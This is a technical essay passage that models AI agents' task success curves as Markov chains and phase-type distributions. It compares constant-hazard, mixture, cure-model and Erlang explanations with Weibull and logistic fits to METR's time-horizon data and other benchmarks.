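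A new run has a 36% chance of lasting two hours, but a run that has already lasted two hours has a 70% chance of lasting two more, even though its own risk of failure has stayed constant. Someone watching a single run could easily conclude that the agent had become more reliable as it worked.

The task may also determine the branch, in which case every run of a hard task is weak. Statisticians call this kind of difference frailty.

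Each branch can itself be a chain with several states. Surya analyses two chains that share the same states but move through them at different speeds, and shows that the surviving runs eventually all come from the chain with the slower final rate of failure. This model grew out of a 1955 study that divided workers into "movers", who changed jobs, and "stayers", who never did. Researchers later extended it to credit ratings and found that firms with the same rating moved to other ratings at different speeds, and that a firm's past ratings helped to predict its future ones. Similarly, if the prospects of two runs in the same recorded state differ with their history, the runs may be in different branches.

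Branches can make the pooled hazard fall even if every run's own hazard rises with time. This happens when the variance in hazard among surviving runs exceeds the average rate at which their hazards rise. Block and Savits cite examples in which every component's failure rate increases but the mixture's decreases over certain intervals. They also describe mixing a component whose failure rate rises very rapidly with one whose rate is constant and lower. The mixture's failure rate must eventually fall to that constant. But if the safest branch's hazard rises, then under fairly mild conditions the pooled hazard eventually rises too.

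### Moving into safer states

A run can also become safer by making progress. A coding agent may have to find the relevant files, get the tests to run and reproduce a bug before it can fix anything. A mistake at this stage might make the run fail, whereas later the tests catch many of the agent's mistakes. If runs only move to phases with the same or a lower exit rate, the first term of the hazard equation is never positive, so the hazard cannot rise.

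Suppose every run starts in a risky phase, where it fails at rate f₁ and moves to a safer phase at rate m. In the safer phase it fails at rate f₂. The survival function is

S(t) = (1 − w) exp(−(f₁ + m)t) + w exp(−f₂t), where w = m/(f₁ + m − f₂)

If f₁ is 2.45% per minute, m is 2.17% and f₂ is 0.29%, then w is one half and the curve is exactly the mixture of half-lives of 15 and 240 minutes. But in this chain every run starts in the riskier phase, and about 47% of runs reach the safer phase before failing.

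### Imitating a long tail with a few phases

A two-branch mixture has a heavy tail only over a limited range of task lengths. Beyond two hours, nearly all the survivors in the example have a half-life of 240 minutes, so success falls exponentially again. Adding branches with longer half-lives extends the range.

Some curves are exact mixtures of infinitely many constant hazards. METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and 50% horizon h is one of them, since

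1/(1 + t/h) = ∫ exp(−λt) × h exp(−λh) dλ

with the integral running over all positive rates λ. The failure rates in this mixture are themselves exponentially distributed, with mean 1/h. For a horizon of one hour, about one run in ten has a rate below 0.1 per hour, and these runs supply 96% of the successes at 32 hours.

A survival function is a mixture of constant hazards exactly when it is completely monotone, meaning that it falls ever more slowly and its higher derivatives continue to alternate in sign. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that the logistic curve meets this condition if β is at most 1, and the Weibull curve if its shape parameter is at most 1. For a logistic fit, β is at most 1 if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. By this test, the curves METR fitted are compatible with a hazard that is constant within each run.

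Complete monotonicity is a stricter condition than a falling hazard. If a mixture's hazard is flat over any stretch of time, the variance of the rates among surviving runs is zero, so those runs all have the same rate and the hazard stays flat from then on. So a hazard that is flat for an hour and then drops can't come from fixed branches with constant rates.

A finite mixture (a hyperexponential distribution) can stay close to such a curve over a wide range. The earlier three-phase chain matched the logistic curve with β = 1 and a one-hour horizon up to about eight hours, and these six branches match it up to about 100:

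| Failures per hour | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of runs | 5.5% | 60% | 26.7% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.26% |

| Task length | Success, logistic | Success, six branches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 52% |
| 10 hours | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 100 hours | 0.99% | 0.92% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.10% | 0.05% |

This works because each branch matters over a limited range of lengths. A branch with rate λ loses few runs before time 1/λ and nearly all of them soon after. In the tail, when the length grows fivefold, the next branch becomes the main source of successes. It has about a fifth of the share, so success falls about fivefold. To imitate a tail proportional to t^(−β), the shares should shrink by a factor of 5^β from one branch to the next. Each additional factor of five in length requires one more branch. Spacing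 the rates by a factor of ten requires fewer branches, but the curve then oscillates around its target by about 11% instead of 2%.

Anja Feldmann and Ward Whitt (1998) published a simple way to choose the branches in work on long-tailed data in communication networks. Far out in the tail only the slowest exponential remains, so the modeller can set its rate and share to match the target there. The modeller then subtracts it, fits the next slowest to what remains at shorter times, and continues until the last exponential, whose share is chosen to bring the total to 1. Sidi and Starobinski (2000) developed another method for power-law tails, which reaches any desired accuracy with few exponentials and few parameters. *An Algorithm for Fitting Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Generalized Hyperexponentials* describes a method that also covers the lognormal distribution, whose density is not completely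 monotone. A generalized hyperexponential allows negative weights, so we can no longer read the weights as shares of runs.

A finite chain imitates these curves imperfectly for both very short and very long tasks. The Weibull curve with shape below 1 and the logistic curve with β below 1 start with an infinite hazard, whereas the chain's hazard starts at a finite value, the average exit rate of its phases. Adding fast phases confines this mismatch to shorter tasks but doesn't remove it.

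### Infinitely many phases and changing clocks

Continuing the list of branches forever, with rates of 0.00032, 0.000064 and so on, makes the tail heavy at all lengths. This adds few parameters, because the ratio between successive rates and the ratio between successive shares determine the rest of the list. Bladt and colleagues introduced phase-type distributions with infinitely many phases in 2015, and Bladt and Rojas-Nandayapa worked out how to estimate them in 2018.

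The infinite list can also be seen as one finite chain slowed by a random factor, drawn once for each run. If that factor has a power-law tail, so does the time to failure. The mean time to failure may then be infinite even though the 50% horizon is finite. This happens with METR's logistic curve for every β up to 1.

In *Inhomogeneous phase–type distributions and heavy tails*, Albrecher and Bladt keep the number of phases finite and multiply all the rates by a common factor c(t) that changes over time. If C(t) is the integral of c from 0 to t, the survival function is

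S(t) = α exp(T C(t)) **1**

This is an ordinary chain whose elapsed time is C(t) instead of t. With c(t) = 1/(1 + t), the chain's elapsed time grows logarithmically and the tail becomes a power law. With C(t) = t^κ, the chain gives a matrix version of the Weibull curve. A single phase with rate 1 and logarithmic time reproduces the logistic curve with β = 1 and a horizon of one hour. Without the time change, approximating that curve up to 100 hours took six branches.

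Such a model is also easy to fit to observed failure times, by transforming them with C and fitting an ordinary phase-type distribution to the result. Albrecher and Bladt fitted a logarithmic version to 1,282 large Dutch fire insurance claims. An earlier model of the same claims used three distributions spliced together.

However, the slowing clock has odd implications for agents. On the logarithmic clock with one phase, a run that has survived three hours has a remaining half-life of four hours. In a chain with several phases, errors, repairs and failures must all slow down by the same factor. It is hard to see why an agent would repair mistakes more slowly just because it makes fewer of them.

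A more natural reading is that the chain's clock counts agent steps while the success curve counts human minutes. A modeller can test this by counting steps in agent logs. If C(t) = ln(1 + t), with t in hours, an eight-hour task should take only about 3.2 times as many steps as a one-hour task. A modeller who joins two tasks also has to decide whether the clock restarts between them. Albrecher and Bladt acknowledge a related drawback, that standard results for processes that repeatedly start afresh no longer apply.

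### Telling the sources apart

Demographers have a similar problem in explaining the mortality plateau. Steinsaltz and Evans, in *Quasistationary distributions for one-dimensional diffusions with killing*, give two standard explanations: the survivors were healthier all along, or ageing slows down. They add a third, that the distribution of states among the survivors stabilises. Death rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

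For agents, a bad start, fixed branches and progress to safety can all produce exactly the same success curve. These three chains all have the survival function of the two-half-life example:

| | Bad start, then recovery | Fixed branches | Progress to safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where runs start | all contaminated | half in each branch | all in the risky phase |
| Failure rates per minute | 2.45% contaminated, 0 clean | 4.62% weak, 0.29% strong | 2.45% risky, 0.29% safe |
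| Moves per minute | 1.91% recover, 0.54% relapse | none | 2.17% become safe |
| Success at 10 minutes, 45 minutes and 8 hours | 80%, 50%, 12.5% | 80%, 50%, 12.5% | 80%, 50%, 12.5% |
| Success at 8 hours if all runs start in the best state | 27% | 25% | 25% |
| Two copies of a run both survive 45 minutes | 25% | 39% | 25% |
| Survivors in the worse state after 4 hours | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

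Improving the start would be useful because it doubles success at eight hours in all three chains. Since the effect is the same in each, it would be a poor way to find out which chain is right.

Copying runs is more informative. A researcher can save the agent's context and files just after it has read the task, then continue two copies separately. With fixed branches, an agent that has misread the task has misread it in both copies, so the copies tend to succeed or fail together. In the other two chains, all runs are in the same state at that point, so the copies succeed or fail independently. The copies have to be made early because later some runs in the other chains have moved to a safer state and some haven't, so their copies also tend to agree.

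Logs can show whether runs start badly and recover or progress to a safer phase. With recovery and relapse, a clean run gets into new trouble about once every three hours, and every late failure follows a relapse. About one in eight of the runs still going at four hours would be in trouble. If runs instead progress to a safer phase, they don't go back, so late failures occur without a return to the earlier kind of trouble.

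Logs can also show which branch a run is in, if the branches differ in something visible. Surya gives the rule for updating the odds from a run's recorded moves. Suppose clean runs pick up errors with probability 0.03 per step in one branch and 0.10 in the other, and the branches are otherwise alike and equally common. If a run has taken 100 steps from the clean state and four of them produced errors, it has a 9% chance of being in the error-prone branch. If ten of them did, the chance is 99.5%.

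If copies do share the same fate, comparing fresh runs of the same task shows whether the branches come from chance misreadings by the agent or from the task's difficulty. If they come from chance misreadings, two fresh runs are independent and both survive 45 minutes 25% of the time. If they come from the task's difficulty, fresh runs agree as often as copies do, and both survive 45 minutes 39% of the time.

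## Structures that keep success nearly constant or make it collapse late

Some success curves hardly fall at all, such as the one Khanal and colleagues found for document processing. A chain can produce a flat stretch like this in at least four ways:

- The agent can repair every error, so no error is fatal.
- Runs can reach a safe state from which they can no longer fail.
- Failure takes several levels of damage, and the agent usually repairs damage faster than it builds up.
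- Failure takes many stages in a row, and nothing reverses them.

The four can look alike on short tasks, but they predict very different results on long ones.

### Errors that are never fatal

Take the clean/contaminated chain with q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, and set the failure probability b to zero. The chain now has no absorbing state, and its survival function stays at 1 forever. A run can still fail its task, though, if the grader passes only runs that end clean. The chance of that is

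P(clean after n steps) = r/(q + r) + q/(q + r) × (1 − q − r)ⁿ

which is 0.893 + 0.107 × 0.72ⁿ for these values. Success is 89.7% after ten steps and 89.3% after a hundred or a million.

The final level depends only on the ratio of r to q, so an agent that makes and repairs errors twice as often has the same success rate on long tasks. To reach 99%, an agent with r = 0.25 would need an error probability of about 0.0025 per step, a twelfth of the value here.

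The assumption that no error is ever fatal is a strong one. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can't undo a sent message the way it can reset a test database. They cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which naive retries after a lost acknowledgment duplicated external effects in 53% of trials. Even reversible errors often last until the end of a run. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action touched a shared or third-party system, yet the agents never fully removed the fault.

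A small chance of a fatal error is hard to detect on short tasks. With b = 0.0005, success drops by only about half a percentage point over the first 100 steps but halves about every 13,000 steps.

Success can also level off at a low rate. Li and Cai found errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one benchmark and 96% on a harder one. There, the model corrected all its errors in only 3.4% of the runs that had any, so about 7% of all runs ended with no uncorrected error. If no error were fatal and success levelled off at 7%, q would have to be about 13 times r.

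### A safe state that runs can reach before failing

Now suppose that a working run fails with probability f = 0.01 per step and becomes safe with probability g = 0.04. A coding agent might become safe by saving a correct version of its work that nothing later can damage. The share of runs that have not failed is

S(n) = g/(f + g) + f/(f + g) × (1 − f − g)ⁿ = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ

This falls to 82% by step 50 and levels off at 80%.

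The earlier step-budget example had the same probabilities, and its success rate rose to 80%. Both curves describe the same chain, but the earlier one shows the share of runs that have succeeded, while this one shows the share that have not failed. The chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* have success as an absorbing state, so the share of runs that have not failed levels off by construction. This leveling off doesn't show that agents become safe partway through a task.

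Medical statisticians have a similar problem with diseases that some patients survive for good. They use cure models, which have the form

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S₀(t)

where π is the cure fraction and S₀ is the survival function of the patients who are not cured. In the chain above, π = 0.8 and S₀(n) = 0.95ⁿ. The runs that eventually fail do so after 20 steps on average, as if their hazard were 5% per step, although every working run has a risk of only 1%. They fail early because a run that avoids failure for long has probably become safe.

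Cure models often assume that the cure is settled at the start, for example because surgery either removed the whole tumour or didn't. If 80% of runs could never fail and the other 20% had a 5% hazard from the first step, the survival function would be exactly the same. Copying runs early would distinguish the two explanations, as with other fixed branches.

A cure fraction is hard to estimate unless researchers follow patients well past the time when uncured patients relapse. In this chain, 95% of the failures happen within 58 steps, so tests of 100 steps would show the plateau. If tests stopped at 20 steps, when survival is still 87%, the estimated plateau would depend mostly on the assumed form of S₀.

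The safe state may also carry a small risk of failure. If runs in that state fail with probability 0.0001 per step, survival is 79% at 100 steps, 73% at 1,000 and 29% at 10,000.

### Several levels of damage

A system can also stay reliable for a long time because no single error can make it fail. Suppose each step adds one level of damage with probability q = 0.03 and, if there is any damage, repairs one level with probability r = 0.25. The run fails when the damage reaches a set number of levels.

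| Levels needed for failure | Mean steps to failure | Survives 100 steps | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33 | 5% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 344 | 75% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 2,970 | 97% | 72% | 3% |
| 4 | 24,886 | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |

Each extra level multiplies the mean time to failure by about r/q, which is 8.3 here, because the next change in a damaged run is 8.3 times as likely to be a one-level repair as one more level of damage. The first extra level multiplies the mean time by 10.3. If damage comes faster than repair, each extra level instead adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

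The hazard in these chains soon settles at a small positive constant, so survival is exponential with a very long half-life. The half-life is also very sensitive to the error rate q. Halving q doubles the mean time to failure when failure takes one level, but multiplies it by about seven when failure takes three.

The voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* works in a similar way. For each move, the MAKER system samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of its rivals. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to choose from, the wrong answer wins with probability

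1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, this is 1% for a lead of one vote, about 0.01% for two, and one in a million for three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the computation needed for a task with s moves grows in proportion to s ln s. But if each agent makes several moves at a time, it grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because separate samples rarely agree on a whole sequence.

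The multiplication depends on the levels failing independently. Wang and colleagues warn that verifiers often share the information of the agent they check, so one false belief can get past both. If such an error makes a run fail immediately with probability 0.0001 per step, the four-level chain's mean time to failure drops from about 24,900 steps to about 7,100, and adding levels cannot raise it above 10,000.

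Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Teams with a flat structure still succeeded on 53% of tasks, while teams arranged in a sequence or hierarchy succeeded on about 3%. The flat teams did better because the evidence could get through by another path.

### Stages in series

If nothing repairs the damage, failure is the last of a fixed number of stages. If the stages have equal rates, this is the Erlang series. Few runs fail early because each must pass through every stage first, and most then fail at around the same time. An agent that gradually uses up a budget might behave like this, and budget exhaustion played a part in 18 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs.

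The table shows the continuous version. The last column compares the length at which 10% of runs survive with the length at which 90% do.

| Stages | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Survives half the mean time | Survives the mean time | Survives twice the mean time | 10% length ÷ 90% length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 61% | 37% | 14% | 22 |
| 4 | 50% | 86% | 43% | 4% | 3.8 |
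| 25 | 20% | 99.9% | 47% | practically 0% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10% | practically 100% | 49% | practically 0% | 1.3 |

If an agent succeeded on 90% of one-hour tasks but only 10% of two-hour tasks, an Erlang series would need about 14 stages to match those rates. If its success instead fell to 10% on 90-minute tasks, the series would need about 40 stages.

Could a cleverer arrangement produce the same drop with fewer phases? Researchers had tried for decades to improve on Erlang's series by adding loops and other paths. David Aldous and Larry Shepp ended the search in *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (1987). They proved that the time to failure of any continuous chain with m phases satisfies

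variance / mean² ≥ 1/m

The left side is the squared coefficient of variation. Only the Erlang distribution with m phases reaches the bound.

*Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta methods* (Weng, Yu and Zhu, 2026) describes the idea behind the proof, which uses a run's mean remaining time to failure, given its current phase. This mean changes only when the run leaves its phase, because the chain has no memory of how long it has been there. The variance of the time to failure equals the average, over runs, of the sum of the squares of these changes.

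The bound follows from counting moves. In every run, the mean remaining time must fall from its starting value to zero. A run that never visits a phase twice has at most m moves. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when there are m equal changes, and it is then m × (mean/m)² = mean²/m. If a run loops, removing the loops leaves a direct route with at most m moves, and the squared changes on the loops only add to the total. Weng and colleagues show that the bound also holds when runs start in different phases.

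So a drop that is twice as sharp needs at least four times as many phases, and a few conditions are unlikely to produce a sudden collapse. Wang and colleagues counted a median of five hops from where a fault enters to where its symptom appears. Even if each hop were a separate phase, the standard deviation of the time from fault to symptom would be at least 45% of its mean.

METR's fitted curves show no sign of stages in series. With stages in series, the 80% horizon is always more than 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and with four equal stages it is 0.63 times. The ratios for METR's models were all about 0.25 or less. However, differences in difficulty between tasks could hide a sharp drop in success within each task.

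Other results make it harder still to get a sharp drop from few phases:

- O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, proved that the Erlang distribution is also the least variable in a stronger sense. One consequence is that, beyond any given length, the area under an m-phase chain's survival curve is at least as large as for the Erlang curve with the same mean.
- He, Horváth and colleagues, in *Moment Bounds of PH Distributions with Infinite or Finite Support*, show that a chain needs at least as many phases as its final hazard times its mean time to failure. If the hazard settles at five times the reciprocal of the mean, the chain has at least five phases.
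- Weng and colleagues prove a similar bound that uses the third moment. If half of all runs fail very close to one hour and the other half very close to three hours, the Aldous–Shepp bound requires about four phases, while the third-moment bound requires about eight.

These limits apply to chains, not to every sum of exponentials. Battagliola and Peralta (2026), in *Least Variable Matrix-Exponential Distributions with Real Spectrum*, studied a wider class of curves that need not come from a chain. With N terms, the smallest squared coefficient of variation is about π²/N² for large N. For N = 100, the standard deviation can be as low as 3% of the mean, compared with 10% for a chain with 100 phases. With three or more terms, no chain of any size can produce the sharpest curves. A modeller who fits exponentials with unrestricted weights may therefore get a steep drop that no set of agent states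 could produce.

Leaving out runs that reached a step limit can also make failures look more concentrated than they are, so a gradual decline in success could look sudden. For m phases, He and colleagues' lower bound on the squared coefficient of variation falls from 1/m to 1/(m(m + 2)) if researchers keep only the runs that failed before a cutoff. With ten phases, the standard deviation could then be as low as 9% of the mean instead of 32%.

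### Discrete chains can fail at a fixed time

A discrete chain can have a variance of zero. If a run moves to the next of 20 states at every step and fails after the last one, it always fails at step 20. Miklós Telek found the smallest possible variation for discrete chains in 2000. Horváth (2003), in *Approximating non-Markovian Behaviour by Markovian Models*, gives the result for chains without loops. With m phases and a mean of M steps, the smallest squared coefficient of variation is

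- R(1 − R)/M² if M is at most m, where R is the fractional part of M
- 1/m − 1/M if M is larger than m

In the least variable chain with 25 phases and a mean of 20.5 steps, half the runs fail at step 20 and half at step 21. If the mean is 100 steps, the standard deviation is at least 17% of the mean, close to the 20% minimum for a continuous chain with 25 phases. At a mean of 1,000 steps, the two minimums are nearly equal.

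So a discrete chain beats the continuous bound by a wide margin only when it has nearly as many phases as the run has steps. To fail at exactly step 100, a chain needs 100 phases. A modeller might still want such a chain to represent a 100-step limit, since it adds no probabilities to estimate. But if agents take different numbers of steps on tasks that take humans the same time, a single step limit would make success drop less sharply when task length is measured in human minutes.

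### Telling the four apart

The next table uses the examples above, with three levels of damage and with 25 stages that last 20 steps each on average. Success means ending clean where errors are never fatal, and not having failed in the other rows.

| Task length in steps | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors never fatal | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
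| Safe state | 82% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three levels of damage | 99% | 97% | 85% | 72% | 3% |
| 25 stages in series | 100% | 100% | 47% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

None of the success rates changes by more than two percentage points between 50 and 100 steps. Tests at 500 and 1,000 steps identify the damage levels and the series, but no test, however long, can distinguish harmless errors from a safe state.

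Recording each run's final state distinguishes a chain whose errors are never fatal from a chain with a safe state. In the first chain, runs that fail the grader are only temporarily contaminated, and 86% of them will be clean if researchers let them continue for ten more steps. In the chain with a safe state, failed runs never recover, and 99% of the runs that survive 100 steps are already in the safe state.

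End states can also show that a collapse is coming before success starts to fall. With three levels of damage, about 88% of the surviving runs have no damage, both at 100 steps and at 1,000. With 25 stages in series, the average run has passed five stages by step 100 and ten by step 200, although almost no runs have failed. A researcher could use this steady progress to predict the drop from short runs alone, but only if the stages leave a visible trace, such as the budget used or the number of unrepaired errors.

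The height of the plateau is weaker evidence of the underlying structure. Damage levels and series both keep success near 100% while the curve is flat, so neither fits the scores of 0.71 to 0.74 on document processing well. Harmless errors, a safe state, or a fixed mix of easy and hard documents could each explain these scores.

Pass/fail data from a flat stretch of the success curve put only loose limits on later success. Suppose 100 runs reach step 50 and all survive to step 100, which makes 5,000 steps without a failure. If the hazard is constant, these data are compatible with any value up to about 0.06% per step (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that value, the half-life is about 1,150 steps, and only 0.25% of runs would survive to step 10,000. If the hazard can rise, as it does with stages in series, the data place no limit on later failures.

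In a finite chain, the probability of survival levels off above zero only if some runs can reach states from which failure is impossible. A flat stretch in the measured success rate can't prove that such states exist, because a very small chance of failure would look the same over the task lengths tested.

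## What fits to agent success curves have found

Since Ord proposed a constant hazard, researchers have fitted other curves to METR's data and to other benchmarks. Zhao proves that a falling hazard in such a fit doesn't show that the hazard falls within a task. But under the prefix assumption, the fits still limit which chains can reproduce an agent's success curve.

### Weibull fits to METR's data

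The Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), has a hazard that falls if the shape κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The scale s sets how long runs last.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's results for 14 models and for the people who attempted the same tasks. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ showed no relation to model size.

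In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls. He was convinced because the Weibull parameter κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull curve and so can never fit better than it.

This agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the models attempted the same tasks. If some of the suite's long tasks are easy for their length, κ comes out low for all the models.

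Errors in the recorded task lengths also lower κ. On a natural-log scale, METR puts the standard deviation σ of these errors at about 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for a researcher's guess. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant. The logarithm of its failure time then has variance π²/6, and the errors add σ². A Weibull curve with the same total spread has

κ = 1/√(1 + 6σ²/π²)

which is 0.85 for one person's time and 0.77 for a guess. So a constant hazard and noisy lengths could together explain the upper part of Hamilton's range. They could not explain a κ of 0.6 unless the noise were much worse, with 80% of recorded lengths within a factor of nine of the truth instead of three or four.

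Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had an impressive 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low κ produces that combination, so he expected the model's κ to be close to the human value. Instead, its κ was similar to those of other models, and only its scale resembled the human value. Ord suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy to say more.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, which has the same number of parameters. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and an analysis of all the models combined slightly favoured the logistic. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fits.

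A near tie is what we should expect. If the two curves have the same 50% horizon and are equally steep there, then

κ = β/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72β

A logistic slope β of 1 therefore corresponds to a κ of about 0.7. METR's logistic fits already had slopes near 1, so the Weibull fits mostly describe the same feature of the data in survival-analysis terms.

The next table compares the curves for κ = 0.6. Its last column shows a parallel chain with three branches. With time measured in 50% horizons, 38% of runs have a failure rate of 0.18, 40% have a rate of 0.8 and 22% have a rate of 7.

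| Task length ÷ 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.83 | Three-branch chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 92% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 63% | 64% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 15% | 9% |

Over this range, a chain with three branches stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the Weibull curve. At 32 times the horizon, the chain's success rate is a third of the Weibull curve's. Fitting the human curve, with κ = 0.37, would require more branches because its failures are spread over a wider range of times.

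### How much METR's horizons depend on the curve

A month after Ord's essay, METR found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, making every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Ord had noticed this pattern in Opus 4.5, so the mistake may explain part of his puzzle. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

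METR then tried eleven alternatives to its logistic fit, including the Weibull curve, a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success, curves with thicker tails, and smoothing methods that assume no particular formula. The choice of fit affected Claude Opus 4.6's horizons the most.

To see which curve predicts best, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. The Weibull curve, the original logistic and one of the smoothing methods did almost as well. The comparison did not include the exponential.

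If the models' success curves share a slope, they are copies of one curve stretched to different lengths. A single chain can then represent every model, with all its rates divided by one factor for each model. A model with twice the horizon would have half the rate of every transition. This description is convenient, but it implies that better agents repair their errors more slowly, which we have little reason to believe.

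The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals, which reflect the particular tasks in the suite, often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the tasks METR has published cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

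METR also tried to correct for noise in the task lengths by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Before the correction, Opus 4.6's horizon was a little over 8 hours with the shared-slope curve and 11 to 12 hours with the ordinary logistic and Weibull curves. After the correction, all three curves gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, but it suggests that errors in the task lengths cause some of the disagreement between the curves.

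### Two other benchmarks

Khanal and colleagues sorted their 396 tasks into four groups by estimated human time. Success fell over the first three groups and then levelled off. The last column below shows the highest success rate possible under a constant hazard, given each model's success rate on the shortest tasks. To find this upper limit, we assume that every task in the first group takes a human the full five minutes and that every task in the other groups takes the shortest time in its group's range.

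| Human time | Success, average of ten models | Most that a constant hazard allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | – |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 76% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50% | 36% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 9% |

So a constant hazard per human minute fits this benchmark badly. Yet Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls *faster* than a constant chance of failure predicts. The open model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat tasks in the third group as about four times as long, which predicts a success rate of 33%, and the actual rate was 22%. But in human time, those tasks are at least six times as long, and usually far longer. Their conclusion could still hold per agent step, if longer tasks take only about four times as many steps.

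They also point out that runs on long tasks fail earlier. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% in the shortest group of tasks to 25% in the longest. They attribute this to errors that persist from step to step. However, every task has three to six subtasks whatever its length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is probably bigger than that of a shorter task.

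A chain can produce a fall followed by a plateau if runs can reach a safe state, or if some branches almost never fail. Mistral Nemo, one of the smaller models, shows this pattern clearly. Its success rate dropped from 54% in the first group to 12% in the second, stayed at 12% in the third and was 8% in the last. Such branches seem most likely to come from different kinds of task. Documents that take a person 45 to 60 minutes to process may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

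The exponential fits mathematics results much better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from a website of computational puzzles. They measured each problem's length by how soon after publication the five fastest people solved it. For each model, they sorted the problems into six bins by length and fitted an exponential to the bins' success rates. The median R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) was 0.92 over 22 models and agent set-ups. For GPT-5.4, the half-life was 4.07 hours, close to the logistic curve's 50% horizon of 4.28 hours.

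An exponential fit with an R² of 0.92 does not rule out a logistic curve. If success exactly followed a logistic curve with β = 1, and the bins lay at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 1.5 and 2.2 times the horizon, an exponential fit would have an R² of 0.94.

In a second, more informative check, Holmes and Schmitt let the exponential start at values other than 100%, and its median starting value was 106%. An exponential fitted this way to the logistic curve in my example would start at about 88%, because that curve falls steeply at first. So these data show no sign of a falling hazard.

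For some models, the hazard may even rise. The logistic fit gives OpenAI's o4-mini an 80% horizon of 11 minutes and a 50% horizon of 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.5. A constant hazard would give a ratio of 0.32, and two equal stages in series would give 0.49. The R² values may not reflect such a steep drop in success, because Holmes and Schmitt left out bins in which a model solved nothing. Each model attempted at most 50 problems, so the ratios are imprecise.

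Holmes and Schmitt caution against taking the good fit as evidence of a constant risk of error. Solving one of these puzzles often depends on finding a single mathematical idea, after which little work remains that could go wrong.

### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

That caution applies to other benchmarks too. Long tasks may be harder for agents because they demand things that short tasks don't, rather than because they allow more time to fail. The success curve would then show how often tasks of a given length are within an agent's ability. Educational testing uses logistic curves this way. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the time the question takes matters only as a clue to its difficulty.

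Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, shows how such an account can produce METR's curve. (In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one competitor beats another equal the ratio of their strengths.) A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. Suppose a task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the agent draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so

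P(success) = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length, this is the logistic curve with β = 1.

The account therefore predicts the slope, which is a free parameter in METR's model. Hilton ran METR's code and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models. Most were a little below 1, as he would expect from noisy task lengths. METR's penalty on steep slopes, in place until March 2026, would also have lowered them. The account doesn't explain the human slope of 0.56.

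Hilton's model, which he offers as an alternative to a constant hazard, is also a mixture of constant hazards. Given the agent's highest number in a run, the agent has the same chance of clearing each subtask in that run. The failure rate varies only between runs, with an exponential distribution of mean 1/n_M. The same mixture, with infinitely many parallel branches, reproduced the logistic curve earlier.

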